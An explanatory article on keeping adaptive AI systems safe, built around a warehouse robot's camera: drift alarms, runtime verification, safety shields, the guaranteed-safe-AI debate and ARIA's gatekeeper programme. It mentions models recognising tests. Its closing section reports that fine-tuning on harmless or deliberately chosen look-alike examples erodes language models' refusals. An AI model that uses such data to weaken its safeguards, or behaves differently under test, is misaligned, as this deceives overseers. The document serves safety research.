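The draft standard warns that more functional adaptability isn't always better, and that in some systems a high degree of it makes unhelpful outcomes more likely because of the system's earlier choices. For instance, a robot that learned to avoid busy aisles would collect fewer images of people and might get worse at detecting them. A model that learns quickly from new images is also quicker to learn from doctored ones. For security in the broad sense, it therefore seems best to measure whether the system keeps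 meeting its requirements, and to treat learning as one possible way of achieving that.

### Robustness and resilience

If the staff switch to dark uniforms, a robust camera model detects them as well as before, without any change to the model. An adaptable system may do worse at first, but it meets its requirements again after retraining or a change of settings, even though the uniforms stay dark. Resilience includes recovering from trouble, but it doesn't require adaptation. A resilient robot might stop when dust from a torn sack covers its lens and resume work once someone has wiped it, with no lasting change needed to the robot or the warehouse.

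The wording of these definitions can affect what engineers test. In a draft of the standard's first edition, ISO (2022) defined robustness as maintaining the level of performance under any circumstances. The new draft replaces "performance" with "functional correctness", meaning that results are right and precise enough. Under the new wording, a camera model that still detects everyone in the dark but takes a second longer could count as robust, even though the robot would brake too late.

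### Four measures and what they hide

The definitions in ISO/IEC 25059 don't include numbers. *Challenges and Contributions in Quality of AI-Based Software* (Hamdani, Abbasi et al., 2026) reviewed 33 studies and found that the most prominent complaint was the limitations of existing quality models. Some of the studies criticize the standard for lacking metrics, thresholds and specific test methods.

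Albertini and colleagues offer an index for correctness at a single moment. They subtract a model's required score from its average score, then divide the result by the average minus the lower end of its confidence interval. A model that averages 89%, with an interval that starts at 87% and a requirement of 88%, gets (89 − 88)/(89 − 87) = 0.5. They consider anything below 1 unacceptable.

A measure of adaptability must also account for time or changing conditions. Let P(t) be the share of people the camera detects at time t, and R the required share, here 99%. In this invented case, the camera detects 99.9% of people until the dark uniforms arrive, then 97% for ten days, and then 99.5% after retraining. The company has also tested the camera in 20 foreseen conditions, such as dim light and rain jackets, and it met the requirement in 18.

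| Measure | Formula | Result for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Performance lost | P before the change − lowest P(t) after it | 2.9 percentage points |
| Time to recover | Time from the change until P(t) is back at R or above and stays there | 10 days |
| Area of the shortfall | ∫ max(0, R − P(t)) dt | 2 points × 10 days = 20 point-days |
| Share of foreseen conditions | Conditions in which P ≥ R ÷ all foreseen conditions | 18/20 = 90% |

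The amount of performance lost doesn't measure how long the loss lasted or how good the system was to begin with. For example, a camera that had always missed 3% of people would have lost no performance.

The time to recover leaves out how badly the system performed in the meantime, and it depends heavily on R. If the company had required only 97%, the robot would have had nothing to recover from. Average performance can also recover while one group of people stays worse off. For example, the retrained camera could detect 99.5% of people overall and still miss most of those who kneel.

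The area combines the depth and duration of a shortfall. At 200 encounters a day, 20 point-days amount to 40 more misses than the requirement allows, which is easier to relate to harm than depth or duration alone. But a shortfall of 20 points for a single day has the same area, and a robot that suddenly misses one person in five probably needs a quicker response. The integral also counts an hour at night, when the aisles are empty, the same as an hour at noon, unless the company weights it by the number of encounters. The "max" in the formula prevents a month above the requirement from offsetting a week below it.

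The share of foreseen conditions does not measure how the system handles conditions nobody foresaw, and it weights rare and common conditions equally. The provider also writes the list of conditions, so it could split one that the camera passes into ten, such as ten shades of daylight. This would raise the result from 18 out of 20 (90%) to 27 out of 29 (93%) without improving the camera.

Nobody can observe P(t) directly, so the company has to decide from individual detections and misses when a run of misses is more than bad luck.

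### A drift alarm for the camera

Drift is a change over time in the data a system receives, or in the relation between its inputs and the correct outputs. Suppose the company wants an alarm if drift pushes the camera's miss rate above 1%. A miss rate of 1% would be unacceptable in the long run, because the robot would collide with someone once in 50,000 encounters, twice the rate its safety case allows.

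Let L be 1 if the camera misses the person in an encounter and 0 if it detects them. A score S starts at 1 and changes after every encounter:

Sₙ = Sₙ₋₁ × (1 + 2(Lₙ − 0.01))

The score starts at 1. Each detection multiplies it by 0.98 and each miss by 2.98, and the alarm goes off if it reaches 20. The score works like the money of a gambler who keeps betting that the miss rate is above 1%.

If the chance p of a miss is at most 1%, the bet is fair or unfavourable, because the expected multiplier is

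1 + 2(p − 0.01) ≤ 1

The expected score therefore never rises above 1, however long the robot runs, even if the gambler stops as soon as the score reaches 20. Let q be the probability that the score has reached 20 by a given time. The stopped score is at least 20 with probability q and at least zero otherwise, so its expected value is at least 20q. Since that value can't exceed 1, q is at most 1/20. Jean Ville published this result, now called Ville's inequality, in 1939. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 5%. At the camera's usual miss rate of one in 1,000, that chance is below one in 100,000.

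An ordinary statistical test doesn't give this protection to someone who keeps checking the results. If the company ran a test with a 5% error rate every evening on that day's encounters alone, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days could be 79%. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) demonstrated the problem with simulated data in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. They compared a standard lower confidence bound with one based on betting, both set to a 10% error rate. Both stayed within that rate when checked once at a fixed time. When the researchers recomputed the bounds as data arrived, the standard bound's error rate soon exceeded 10%, while the betting bound's stayed within it.

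To see how quickly the alarm detects a real problem, suppose the miss rate rises to 3%. Logarithms turn the multiplications into additions, and the average gain per encounter is

0.03 × ln 2.98 + 0.97 × ln 0.98 ≈ 0.0328 − 0.0196 = 0.0132

The logarithm of the score has to rise by ln 20 ≈ 3.00, so the alarm comes after roughly 3.00/0.0132 ≈ 230 encounters on average, or a little over a day. This estimate is slightly low because the miss that sets off the alarm usually carries the score well past 20. Allowing for that gives about 260 encounters.

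The speed depends on how much worse the camera has become. At a miss rate of 5%, the same approximation gives about 85 encounters. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes a related method whose expected delay is also shorter when average loss rises more. Rare misses take longer to judge. The company would need about ten times as many encounters to distinguish a miss rate of 0.3% from a limit of 0.1% as to distinguish 3% from 1%.

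### What the alarm assumes

The bound on false alarms holds as long as the chance of a miss in each encounter, given everything that happened before, is at most 1%. The encounters don't have to be independent. If a worker whose jacket confuses the system walks past repeatedly, the chance of a miss can rise above 1%, and from a score of 1, three misses in quick succession are enough to set off the alarm. The miss rate for the month might still be below 1%, but the company would probably want to know that the jacket causes misses.

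The estimate of 230 encounters also assumes that encounters are independent, that the miss rate stays at 3%, and that the score is 1 when the trouble starts. The last assumption holds for a bad retrained model if the company starts a new score with each model, but not for dark uniforms that arrive in the middle of the month, because a long run of detections lowers the score. After one good week, the score would typically be below one in a hundred billion, and at a miss rate of 3% it would take about ten days to return to 1.

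The usual remedy is to reset the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1, a procedure called CUSUM. Each reset gives another chance for a false alarm, so the 5% limit no longer holds. Engineers instead state the average run length, which is the average time to a false alarm when nothing is wrong. For this score, the average run length is guaranteed to be at least as many encounters as the alarm threshold, so a threshold of 20 guarantees an average of only 20 encounters, or a tenth of a day. A threshold of 20,000 seems reasonable for the warehouse, because it guarantees an average of at least 100 days and the alarm still detects a rise to 3% within about four days.

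The 2 in the formula sets the size of the bet. It is close to the best choice for detecting a rise to 3%, but too large for detecting smaller rises. At any miss rate below about 1.8%, the score tends to shrink, so the camera could miss 1.5% of people indefinitely without setting off the alarm. A bet of 0.5 would detect a rate of 1.5%, but only after about 2,700 encounters, or two weeks.

Most importantly, someone or something has to notice the misses, since a camera doesn't record its own failure to detect a person. The company learns of a miss when the proximity sensor stops the robot or when someone reviews the images. If it notices only half of them, a true rate of 3% looks like 1.5%, and the alarm may not go off. The bound on false alarms would still hold, which could give the company misplaced confidence. Staff could stage a few misses to check the records, just as testers plant attempts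 to check a frontier model's monitors.

### Harmful and harmless changes

Many changes in the data do no harm. If the supplier starts wrapping pallets in blue plastic, every image looks different, but the camera may detect people just as well as before. An alarm that reacted to any difference would stop the robot needlessly, and staff might learn to ignore it.

Podkopaev and Ramdas monitor the loss, such as the share of wrong answers, rather than the inputs. They calculate an upper confidence bound on the loss before deployment and a lower bound on the loss since then, which they update as data arrives. An alarm goes off when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a tolerance chosen in advance. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most a chosen level δ, even if the data keeps changing.

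In one experiment, researchers trained a small neural network on clean images of handwritten digits, then fed it distorted ones in batches of 50. They treated a rise of 10 percentage points in the error rate as harmful. Of the distortions tested, only shifting the digits was consistently harmful. To a human eye it was arguably the mildest, so engineers who relied on appearance could easily have overlooked it. In another experiment, a model gave a set of possible labels for each photograph, and the loss was the share of sets without the right label. Of three levels of fog, only the most severe was consistently harmful.

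When conditions keep changing, the method tracks the average loss since monitoring began, which can be slow to reflect a change. If the robot's camera misses 0.1% of people for 100 days and 3% after that, the average takes another 45 days to reach 1%. Podkopaev and Ramdas also describe a version for sudden changes that starts a new test at every point in time.

### Betting on surprising data

A conformal test martingale is a betting score that doesn't need a tolerated loss. For each new case, it uses a measure of strangeness, such as the gap between the model's prediction and the right answer. It then calculates the share of cases so far that are at least as strange, with ties broken at random. If the data comes from an unchanging source, this share, the conformal p-value, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The score can therefore bet against that by multiplying itself after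 each case by

1 + ε(p − 0.5)

where ε is −1, 0 or 1, chosen before p is known. With ε = −1, an unusually strange case with p = 0.05 multiplies the score by 1.45. As long as nothing has changed, the average multiplier is 1, so Ville's inequality again limits false alarms. But "false" here means that nothing changed, so an alarm about harmless blue plastic would count as correct.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) tries to keep the speed of this approach without the needless alarms. It gives past cases more weight if they resemble the inputs the system now receives. If only the mixture of inputs has changed and the weights are accurate, the p-values stay evenly spread and the score doesn't grow. A second score monitors only the inputs and helps to diagnose why the main score has risen. If both scores rise, the inputs have probably changed too much for reweighting to correct. If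 only the main score rises, the relation between inputs and right answers has probably changed. In the paper's example of a model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, both scores could rise if the hospital's patients became much older, while only the main score could rise if a new microbe made children unusually ill.

One test used data from a US survey of medical spending, with a harmless change introduced after 500 of 3,000 cases. The model's prediction intervals still contained the right answer at least as often as intended, but the unweighted score raised an alarm, while the weighted score did not. In another test, on photographs with altered brightness, the weighted score raised an alarm only at the most severe level tested.

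They also measured how many cases each method needed to detect a harmful change in the relation between inputs and answers, with the chance of ever raising a false alarm limited to 1%:

| Data | Weighted score | Unweighted score | Podkopaev and Ramdas's method (with weighted intervals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 115 | 537 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 192 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 803 |

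Both betting scores were more than three times as fast as monitoring the loss. The weighting barely changed the speed, so its benefit is avoiding needless alarms. The advantage over monitoring the loss was much smaller when the methods were set to a common average run length of 20,000 cases. On the bicycle data, both approaches then took about 155 cases. A company that cares only about a specific loss, such as missed people, may therefore prefer to monitor it directly, because an alarm then has an obvious meaning.

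Early versions of the paper omitted a condition for the p-values to be independent. New data may depend on which past values occurred, but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues added the condition after finding a counterexample with only three observations. They report that their experiments are unaffected because the condition holds in the setting they tested. Anyone using the method in another setting would have to check that it holds there too. For example, it could fail if the robot's route depended on the last person it met.

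### Late and missing labels

All these methods need the right answers, or labels, for at least some cases, but labels often arrive late or not at all. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method can process labels in delayed batches. The limit on false alarms still holds, but the alarm comes later, so people are exposed to the faulty system for longer. With a miss rate of 3% and a sensor that fails in one case out of 500, the robot has about a 1.4% chance of hitting someone during the 230 encounters before the alarm. If the labels arrive a month late, that chance rises to about 30%.

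Labelling only some images also slows the alarm. If people check one encounter in ten, chosen at random, 230 checked encounters take more than 11 days. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce this delay by having another model label the rest. They correct its mistakes by comparing its labels with the true ones wherever both exist:

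estimated loss = true loss on checked cases + η × (model-labelled loss on unchecked cases − model-labelled loss on checked cases)

Suppose people check 100 of the robot's images and find that the camera missed someone in 3%. A larger model's labels give 5% for the same images, so the model seems to overcount, and 4% for 1,500 others. The number η controls how much the estimate relies on the model's labels. With η = 1, the estimate is 3% + (4% − 5%) = 2%. The estimate is right on average even if the model's labels are poor, as long as the checked and unchecked images come from the same source. Poor labels can still make the estimate less precise, so the method sets η using earlier data.

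In their tests, each time step brought one true label and 15 unlabelled cases. When photographs became increasingly noisy, the loss passed its limit at step 600. Their method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a method that used only the true labels did so at about step 800. A method without any true labels raised no alarm in the period tested. When a language model began to receive harder questions, the loss passed its limit at step 280. Their method raised an alarm at about step 500, and the method that used only true labels did so at about step 530. Alarms came sooner with a better labelling model, after an average of 450 steps with GPT-4.1 and 509 with the weakest labeller.

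These gains are useful but modest. In most of the tests, Zhang and colleagues allowed a false alarm rate of up to 25%, five times the robot's limit. The result for monitoring without labels is also a warning to companies that hope to avoid paying people to check. Such methods rely on assumptions about how well the model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, and drift can break those assumptions.

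The first labels to arrive may not be typical, either. Clear images of people walking in good light take seconds to label, but two reviewers may argue for days over a dark shape behind a rack. If the company updates its score as labels arrive, it will see the easy cases first and underestimate the miss rate. It can avoid this by choosing images at random and waiting for every label in a batch before updating the score, but this delays the alarm until the slowest label arrives.

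## Keeping a system within limits while it adapts

When a drift alarm shows that the robot's camera has got worse, engineers may need days to find the cause and retrain the model. In the meantime, the robot can carry on, slow down or stop. Self-adaptive software chooses automatically by changing its own settings while it runs. Because an automatic change could make things worse, engineers recheck the requirements before each change, or set limits that hold whatever the learned parts of the system do.

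### The loop in self-adaptive software

A common design, called MAPE-K, has four steps: monitor, analyse, plan and execute. The K stands for knowledge, a model of the system and its surroundings that all four steps use. In the warehouse, the software would count the people the camera missed (monitor), work out whether a collision has become too likely (analyse), choose a new speed limit (plan) and send it to the motors (execute). The model would contain the failure rates of the camera and the proximity sensor at each speed.

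Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues (2012), in *Self-Adaptive Software Needs Quantitative Verification at Runtime*, describe what the loop has to preserve with a formula:

S, D ⊨ R

S is the specification of the software, D the assumptions about its surroundings and R the requirements. The formula means that if the software meets S and the surroundings match D, R holds. This can go wrong after release if the software doesn't meet S, the surroundings stop matching D, or R never captured what people wanted. The loop deals with changes in D. For example, it could respond when a camera misses more people in dim light, but it wouldn't add kneeling workers to a requirement that omits them.

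Researchers differ on how much people should be involved. Filieri, Tamburrelli and Ghezzi want software that can adapt with little or no human intervention (*Supporting self-adaptation via quantitative verification and sensitivity analysis at run time*). Cabrero-Daniel, Fazelidehkordi and Ratushniak, who discuss heavy mining vehicles, want people to be able to override the software at all times, partly because robustness checks may miss ethical values (*Trustworthy "blackbox" Self-Adaptive Systems*). A compromise for the warehouse would be to let the robot lower its own speed limit but allow only a person to raise it again.

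### Rechecking a requirement while the system runs

In runtime quantitative verification, the shared model contains probabilities. It is often a Markov chain, a diagram of states in which each arrow to a next state has a probability. The software updates the probabilities from observations and recalculates whether each requirement still holds. If one doesn't, the software looks for a configuration that meets it.

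Calinescu and colleagues use the example of a medical service that analyses a patient's data and may then change a drug or send an alarm. At most 0.5% of analyses may lead to an alarm that fails. Let y be the failure rate of the analysis and x that of the alarm. Since 12% of successful analyses call for an alarm, the probability is

P₁ = (1 − y) × 0.12 × x

With y = 0.15% and x = 4%, P₁ is about 0.48%, which meets the requirement. If x rises above about 4.2%, P₁ no longer meets it, and the software has to find another alarm provider.

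Patients can also trigger the alarm themselves. If it fails when they do, the estimate of x goes up, and the recalculation may show that alarms after an analysis will fail too often, even though none has failed yet. Similarly, every person the robot's camera misses but its sensor detects is evidence about future collisions.

Checking a large Markov chain can take too long for a running system. Developers can derive a formula such as P₁ before release, so that the software only has to insert new failure rates. The software can also recheck only the parts of the model that a change affects. Calinescu and colleagues report that this has cut the time by a factor of up to 100.

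### The robot's collision calculation

Suppose the company moves the robot to a darker warehouse, where the camera misses 1% of people, and fits a better proximity sensor, which fails to stop the robot in time in 0.1% of cases. The requirement is a collision probability of at most 1% over 1,000 encounters, or five days' work. (All these numbers are invented. The limit is almost the same as the safety case's one collision in 100,000 encounters.) If m is the camera's miss rate, s the sensor's failure rate and n the number of encounters, then

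P = 1 − (1 − ms)ⁿ

Here ms is the probability of a collision in one encounter.

| Situation | Camera misses | Sensor fails | Collision within 1,000 encounters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal speed, before drift | 1% | 0.1% | 0.995% | Pass |
| Normal speed, after drift | 3% | 0.1% | 2.96% | Fail |
| Lower speed, after drift | 3% | 0.03% | 0.90% | Pass |

Slower driving reduces sensor failures because the robot needs less room to stop. The software would therefore choose the lower speed, and the warehouse would move fewer pallets until the company had a better camera model.

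The first pass has a very small margin. If the company estimated the 1% from 100 misses in 10,000 encounters, the true miss rate could easily be 1.2%, which gives a collision probability of 1.19%. Running the check with the highest plausible miss rate would be safer.

Old data can also make the response too weak. Suppose the software starts from those 10,000 encounters and the camera then misses 30 of the next 1,000 people. The combined estimate is 130 misses in 11,000 encounters, or about 1.2%, although the current rate is 3%. The software detects that the requirement fails, but it might reduce speed only slightly, bringing sensor failures down to 0.08%. That would be enough at a miss rate of 1.2%, but at the true rate the collision probability would still be 2.4%. Giving recent encounters more weight makes the estimate catch up sooner but also fluctuate more.

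The 0.03% figure for the lower speed needs evidence too. By the 3/n rule, the company would need about 10,000 stops at that speed without a failure. It would have to stage them, because at a 3% miss rate the sensor has to catch only about six people a day, and 10,000 real stops would take more than four years.

### When the same dust blinds both

Multiplying m by s again assumes that the camera and the sensor fail independently. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the general rule that if two redundant parts each fail at most once in n cases, and fail independently, they fail together at most once in n² cases. Engineers like redundancy for this reason, but dust could remove most of the benefit by making both the camera and the sensor fail at once.

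Let d be the share of encounters in which dust blinds both devices. The probability of a collision in one encounter is then

d + (1 − d)ms

If d is one in 100,000, the collision probability at the lower speed rises from 0.90% to 1.88%, so the robot fails. Even with a sensor that never failed in clean air, the robot would only just pass, because the dust alone accounts for 0.995%. To pass at the lower speed, the company would have to show that such dust occurs no more than about once in 950,000 encounters, or once in 13 years for one robot.

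The software can't detect this by monitoring m and s separately, because both could look normal for years. A dust meter that stops the robot would work better, provided the dust doesn't also clog the meter.

### ENTRUST and its two case studies

Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues (2017), in *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases*, combine the loop with a safety case in a method called ENTRUST. Before release, engineers verify the controller that runs the loop and write a safety case with some evidence left blank. Whenever the controller chooses a new configuration, the software fills the blanks with fresh verification results. They tried this on prototypes of an underwater vehicle and a currency trading system:

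| | Underwater vehicle | Currency trading |
|---|---|---|
| Configurations | 147 (7 sensor combinations at 21 speeds) | 64 (two providers for each of six services) |
| Main requirements | At least 20 accurate measurements and at most 120 joules per 10 metres | At least 90% of runs succeed; services respond within 5 seconds |
| If the controller finds no suitable configuration in 2 seconds | The vehicle stops | The system places no orders |
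| Time to check all configurations | Under 1.5 seconds | Under 2 seconds |

In one test, a sensor on the vehicle slowed from four measurements a second to one. The controller switched to a different pair of sensors and raised the vehicle's speed from 2.8 to 3.2 metres per second. Without the change, the vehicle would have made only 13 accurate measurements per 10 metres. Leaving all three sensors on wasn't an option, because that always used too much energy.

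The checking time grows exponentially with the size of the system, and Calinescu and colleagues consider their version suitable for up to hundreds of configurations. With six sensors and the same 21 speeds, the vehicle would have 1,323 configurations. Checking them at ten milliseconds each would take about 13 seconds, and the vehicle would have stopped long before the controller finished.

The changes in these tests were simulated failures and recoveries, and the method assumes that the underlying system and its requirements are correct. The results are good evidence that the controller picks the right configuration for its model, but weaker evidence that the vehicle would cope with a real ocean. Both systems also have an obvious safe state to fall back on, but a warehouse robot may not, because it could block a fire exit by stopping.

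### Limits that hold whatever the learned part does

Engineers can use runtime verification to choose among configurations. They can also check each action just before it happens, and block or change it if it could lead to harm. Three ways to do this are the Simplex architecture, shields and control barrier functions.

The Simplex architecture pairs a capable but unproven controller with a simple, verified backup. A monitor switches to the backup while it can still keep the system safe. For example, a robot that drives at 2 metres per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared has a stopping distance of v²/2a = 2 metres. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the robot can travel another 0.2 metres between checks, so the backup has to start braking 2.2 metres from an obstacle. The robot then never hits a stationary obstacle, however badly the main controller plans. But this guarantee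 relies on a correct model of the brakes. Oil on the floor that halved the braking force would double the stopping distance, and the robot would hit the obstacle.

A shield filters the actions of a reinforcement learning system. Engineers build a simplified model of the surroundings with a finite number of states and mark the harmful ones. They then mark every state in which every available action could lead to a marked state, and repeat this until they find no more. The shield blocks any action that could lead to a marked state. For example, it would stop a robot from entering a narrow aisle if another robot could enter from the far end and neither could reverse. Within the model, a system that starts in an unmarked state never reaches a harmful one, even while it is still learning. However, two robots in a warehouse with 100 positions have 10,000 joint states and five have ten billion,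 so engineers usually have to simplify the model further or shield one aisle at a time.

A control barrier function h measures how far a system is from danger. It is positive inside the safe region and zero at the edge. The controller may choose any action that satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. The closer the system is to the edge, the more slowly it may approach. From this condition it follows that h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt), so h never falls below zero. If the main controller asks for something that breaks the condition, the software substitutes the nearest action that satisfies it.

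For a robot driving towards racking, h could be the distance to the racking minus a margin of half a metre. Then dh/dt is −v, and the condition becomes v ≤ αh. The robot's brakes limit α. When the speed follows αh exactly, the robot slows down at a rate of αv, so with a top speed of 2 metres per second and brakes of 1 metre per second squared, α can be at most 0.5. The robot then has to start slowing down 4 metres before the margin, although it could stop in 2. From that point, it takes more than seven seconds to come within 10 centimetres of the margin, compared with less than three if it braked as late as possible.

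| Mechanism | Guarantee | Model it needs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | The backup takes over while it can still prevent harm | How the machine moves under the backup | The backup often takes over when the main controller would have coped |
| Shield | No allowed action leads to a harmful state | A finite model of states and actions | Blocks some useful actions; large models are hard to compute |
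| Control barrier function | The system never leaves the safe region | Equations of motion and the limits of the brakes | The machine slows down early |

All three restrict what a system does with the information it has. They can keep the robot away from racking on its map or from another robot that reports its position. But if neither the camera nor the sensor detects a worker, the software treats the aisle as empty and allows full speed. These mechanisms work well against bad planning, but for undetected people the company still depends on the failure rates in the collision calculation.

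### Proofs about neural networks

To limit detection errors in the same way, engineers would need a proof about the camera model itself, a neural network. It calculates its output in many small steps, often of the form max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum. A verifier can start with a range of inputs and work out the range of results after each step. If one pixel's brightness x lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and another's, y, between 0.1 and 0.3, then max(0, 2x − y) lies between 0.5 and 1.1. If the final score stays above the threshold for "person" throughout its range, the network detects the person in every image within those limits, including those nobody tested.

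The calculated ranges can be much wider than the true ones. If two steps both pass on x and a third subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0, but a verifier that tracks only the ranges must allow any value from −0.2 to 0.2. These errors build up from layer to layer. An exact method can avoid them by considering separately whether each max(0, z) gives zero or z, but 300 such steps have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Software can rule out many combinations at once, though not always enough.

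Steve Omohundro, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, wrote in a comment on Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that researchers have verified properties of simpler networks, but he thinks this approach is unlikely to be practical for transformers, the networks behind current language models. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), likewise says that a direct proof may not be feasible for a network that controls a power grid, and she considers neural certificates more promising. A certificate is a mathematical function whose existence implies the property, such as one whose value decreases no matter what the system does, like the energy of a ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl. Training can find the function, and checking it is much easier than finding it.

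But better algorithms won't let engineers prove the property they most want to prove, that the camera detects a kneeling worker in any image that shows one. To state that property formally, they would have to define the set of all such images, and they can't. They can define a narrower set exactly, such as "this image with every pixel up to 5% darker", and perhaps prove that the camera still detects the person in those images.

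### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose "guaranteed safe AI", which uses three parts to provide an explicit guarantee. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm, so a sound proof that a robot's collision probability stays below 1% would qualify.

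In the version Omohundro describes, the AI must supply a proof with each action it proposes. A simple program, the gatekeeper, checks the proof and allows the action only if the proof is valid. The check doesn't depend on how the AI chose the action, so the method could also work for models that nobody can verify directly.

The main argument for the proposal is that testing can't rule out failures nobody has found, especially if a model can recognise tests. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory reduced failures to below 0.4% per decade. Better materials and inspections probably helped too, but theory let engineers calculate loads that no test had covered.

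They also calculate what an imperfect world model does to a guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe for n steps according to the model is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 1/1,000 and n = 1,000, that is only 37%. For the robot's requirement of 99% over 1,000 encounters, ε could be no more than about 1 in 100,000, even if the proof ruled out every collision in the model. Showing that a model of a warehouse is that accurate could take as much testing as showing directly that the robot collides that rarely, unless engineers can break the model into parts and check each with less testing.

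### Does a proof reach the real world?

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) objects that a proof is about symbols, which may not match the world. For example, engineers formally verified that the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars was free of certain internal bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself or about whether a transistor would fail on the way. By one estimate Dickson cites, about 80% of the risk of failure in Mars missions comes from sources other than software.

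A proof also can't correct a bad specification. The Mars Polar Lander crashed even though its software met its requirements, so a valid proof that it met them would not have prevented the crash.

Dickson thinks the most serious AI threats are the hardest to model. To prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless, he argues, researchers would need to simulate a human body for years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Omohundro replies that this proof is unnecessary, because a safety board could approve a list of sequences and engineers could prove that a synthesis machine makes nothing else. This is a good answer for DNA machines, although the board could still approve a harmful sequence by mistake. It is less helpful for chatbots, since nobody can list all the harmless things a chatbot might say.

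Ammann's reply is that a model can be reliable without being exact. It can allow for more possibilities than will really occur, as long as it doesn't leave out any that matter. Engineers call this a sound over-approximation. For the robot, they needn't predict where a worker will walk. They can assume that anyone might walk straight towards it at up to w metres per second. With brakes of 1 metre per second squared, the robot takes v seconds and v²/2 metres to stop, so with a one-metre sensor it stops before contact if

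v²/2 + wv ≤ 1

If the model assumes that people stand still, the robot can drive at 1.4 metres per second. If the model allows for people walking at 1.5 metres per second, the robot is limited to 0.56, and if it allows for people running at 5, the limit falls to 0.2, which is probably too slow to be useful. A model that allows for a wider range of behaviour is easier to trust but restricts the robot more. Such over-approximation can therefore work for machines that can slow down harmlessly, but it becomes much harder when the model has to include everything a person might do after reading a chatbot's answer.

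In a comment on Ammann's reply, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a critic who attended the workshop where researchers drafted the proposal, called it "risible" to claim that useful over-approximations are feasible. Like Ammann, he supports monitoring a system while it runs, but he says this would be pointless if people really believed they had a guarantee. That seems wrong, because the guarantee depends on the world model, and a monitor can detect when observations stop matching the model. Still, he has a point about the word "guaranteed", which could lead customers to overlook this dependence. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he welcomes AI tools that produce verified software but doesn't consider them a substitute for other work on AI safety.

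Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model only makes them explicit. They are right about this, and explicit assumptions are easier to challenge. They also argue that if nobody can model the world well enough to show that a system is safe, then presumably nobody can ensure its safety by other means either. This goes too far, because a trial on a real warehouse floor can reveal that staff kneel even if no engineer thought to include kneeling in a model. The company needs both proofs, which cover untested cases within the model, and trials, which can expose cases the model omits.

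### What has become of the proposal

The main test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme that Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began in 2024 with David Dalrymple as director. He wanted to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers.

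In November 2025 the programme cancelled its plan to fund a team that would develop specialised AI for the purpose. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably gain the necessary skills anyway. The programme moved the £18 million set aside for this work to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Dalrymple has since become an adviser, and Ammann now directs the programme.

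The programme's aims have also changed. In May 2026 Ammann wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now focuses first on cybersecurity. An earlier American programme in that field had shown that verified software components could withstand sustained attacks by testers, even on a crewed helicopter. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between infrastructure such as power stations and water systems.

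Ammann also argues that people can no longer check software as fast as AI writes it. She cites MirrorCode, an experiment published by the research organisation Epoch AI in April 2026, in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit without human help. The same work would have taken a human engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. If AI also has to prove that its code meets a specification, a small trusted program can check the proof, and a mistake in the code can get through only if the checker or the specification is also wrong.

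As AI takes over more of the proving, people will have to spend more of their time on the specifications and assumptions. For a firewall, this mostly means deciding which messages may pass, which engineers can specify precisely. For the warehouse robot, someone still has to anticipate situations such as the kneeling worker.

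## Deciding which updates to accept

Suppose a company retrains a warehouse robot's camera model every month. Each time, someone has to decide whether the new model may replace the old one. The safety case covers only the version the company tested. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) warns that changing a learned component can invalidate an accepted assurance case. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* therefore makes any declaration of assurance depend on its being maintained, including through revalidation at intervals or after particular events.

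### Harmless training data and less safe models

A common way to adapt a language model to a job is fine-tuning, or training the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. By then, the developer has usually trained the model to refuse harmful requests. Qi and other researchers showed in 2023 that fine-tuning can weaken these refusals even when the new examples are harmless. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites that work and later studies as showing that just 100 harmless examples can severely reduce a model's safety. Filters for toxic text can't prevent this, because the examples contain nothing toxic.

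*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports the effect in two older open models, LLaMA-2 and Mistral. After both models were fine-tuned on maths problems, sentiment labels or code, attempts to get harmful answers from them succeeded more often. The paper treats this as catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses an old skill while learning a new one. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found that models that process sound can lose their safety training in the same way.

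*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes how He and others selected harmless examples that resembled harmful ones in a model's internal calculations. Fine-tuning on these examples made the model less safe. A person reading them would have found no reason to reject them, so checking the training data can't replace testing the model afterwards.

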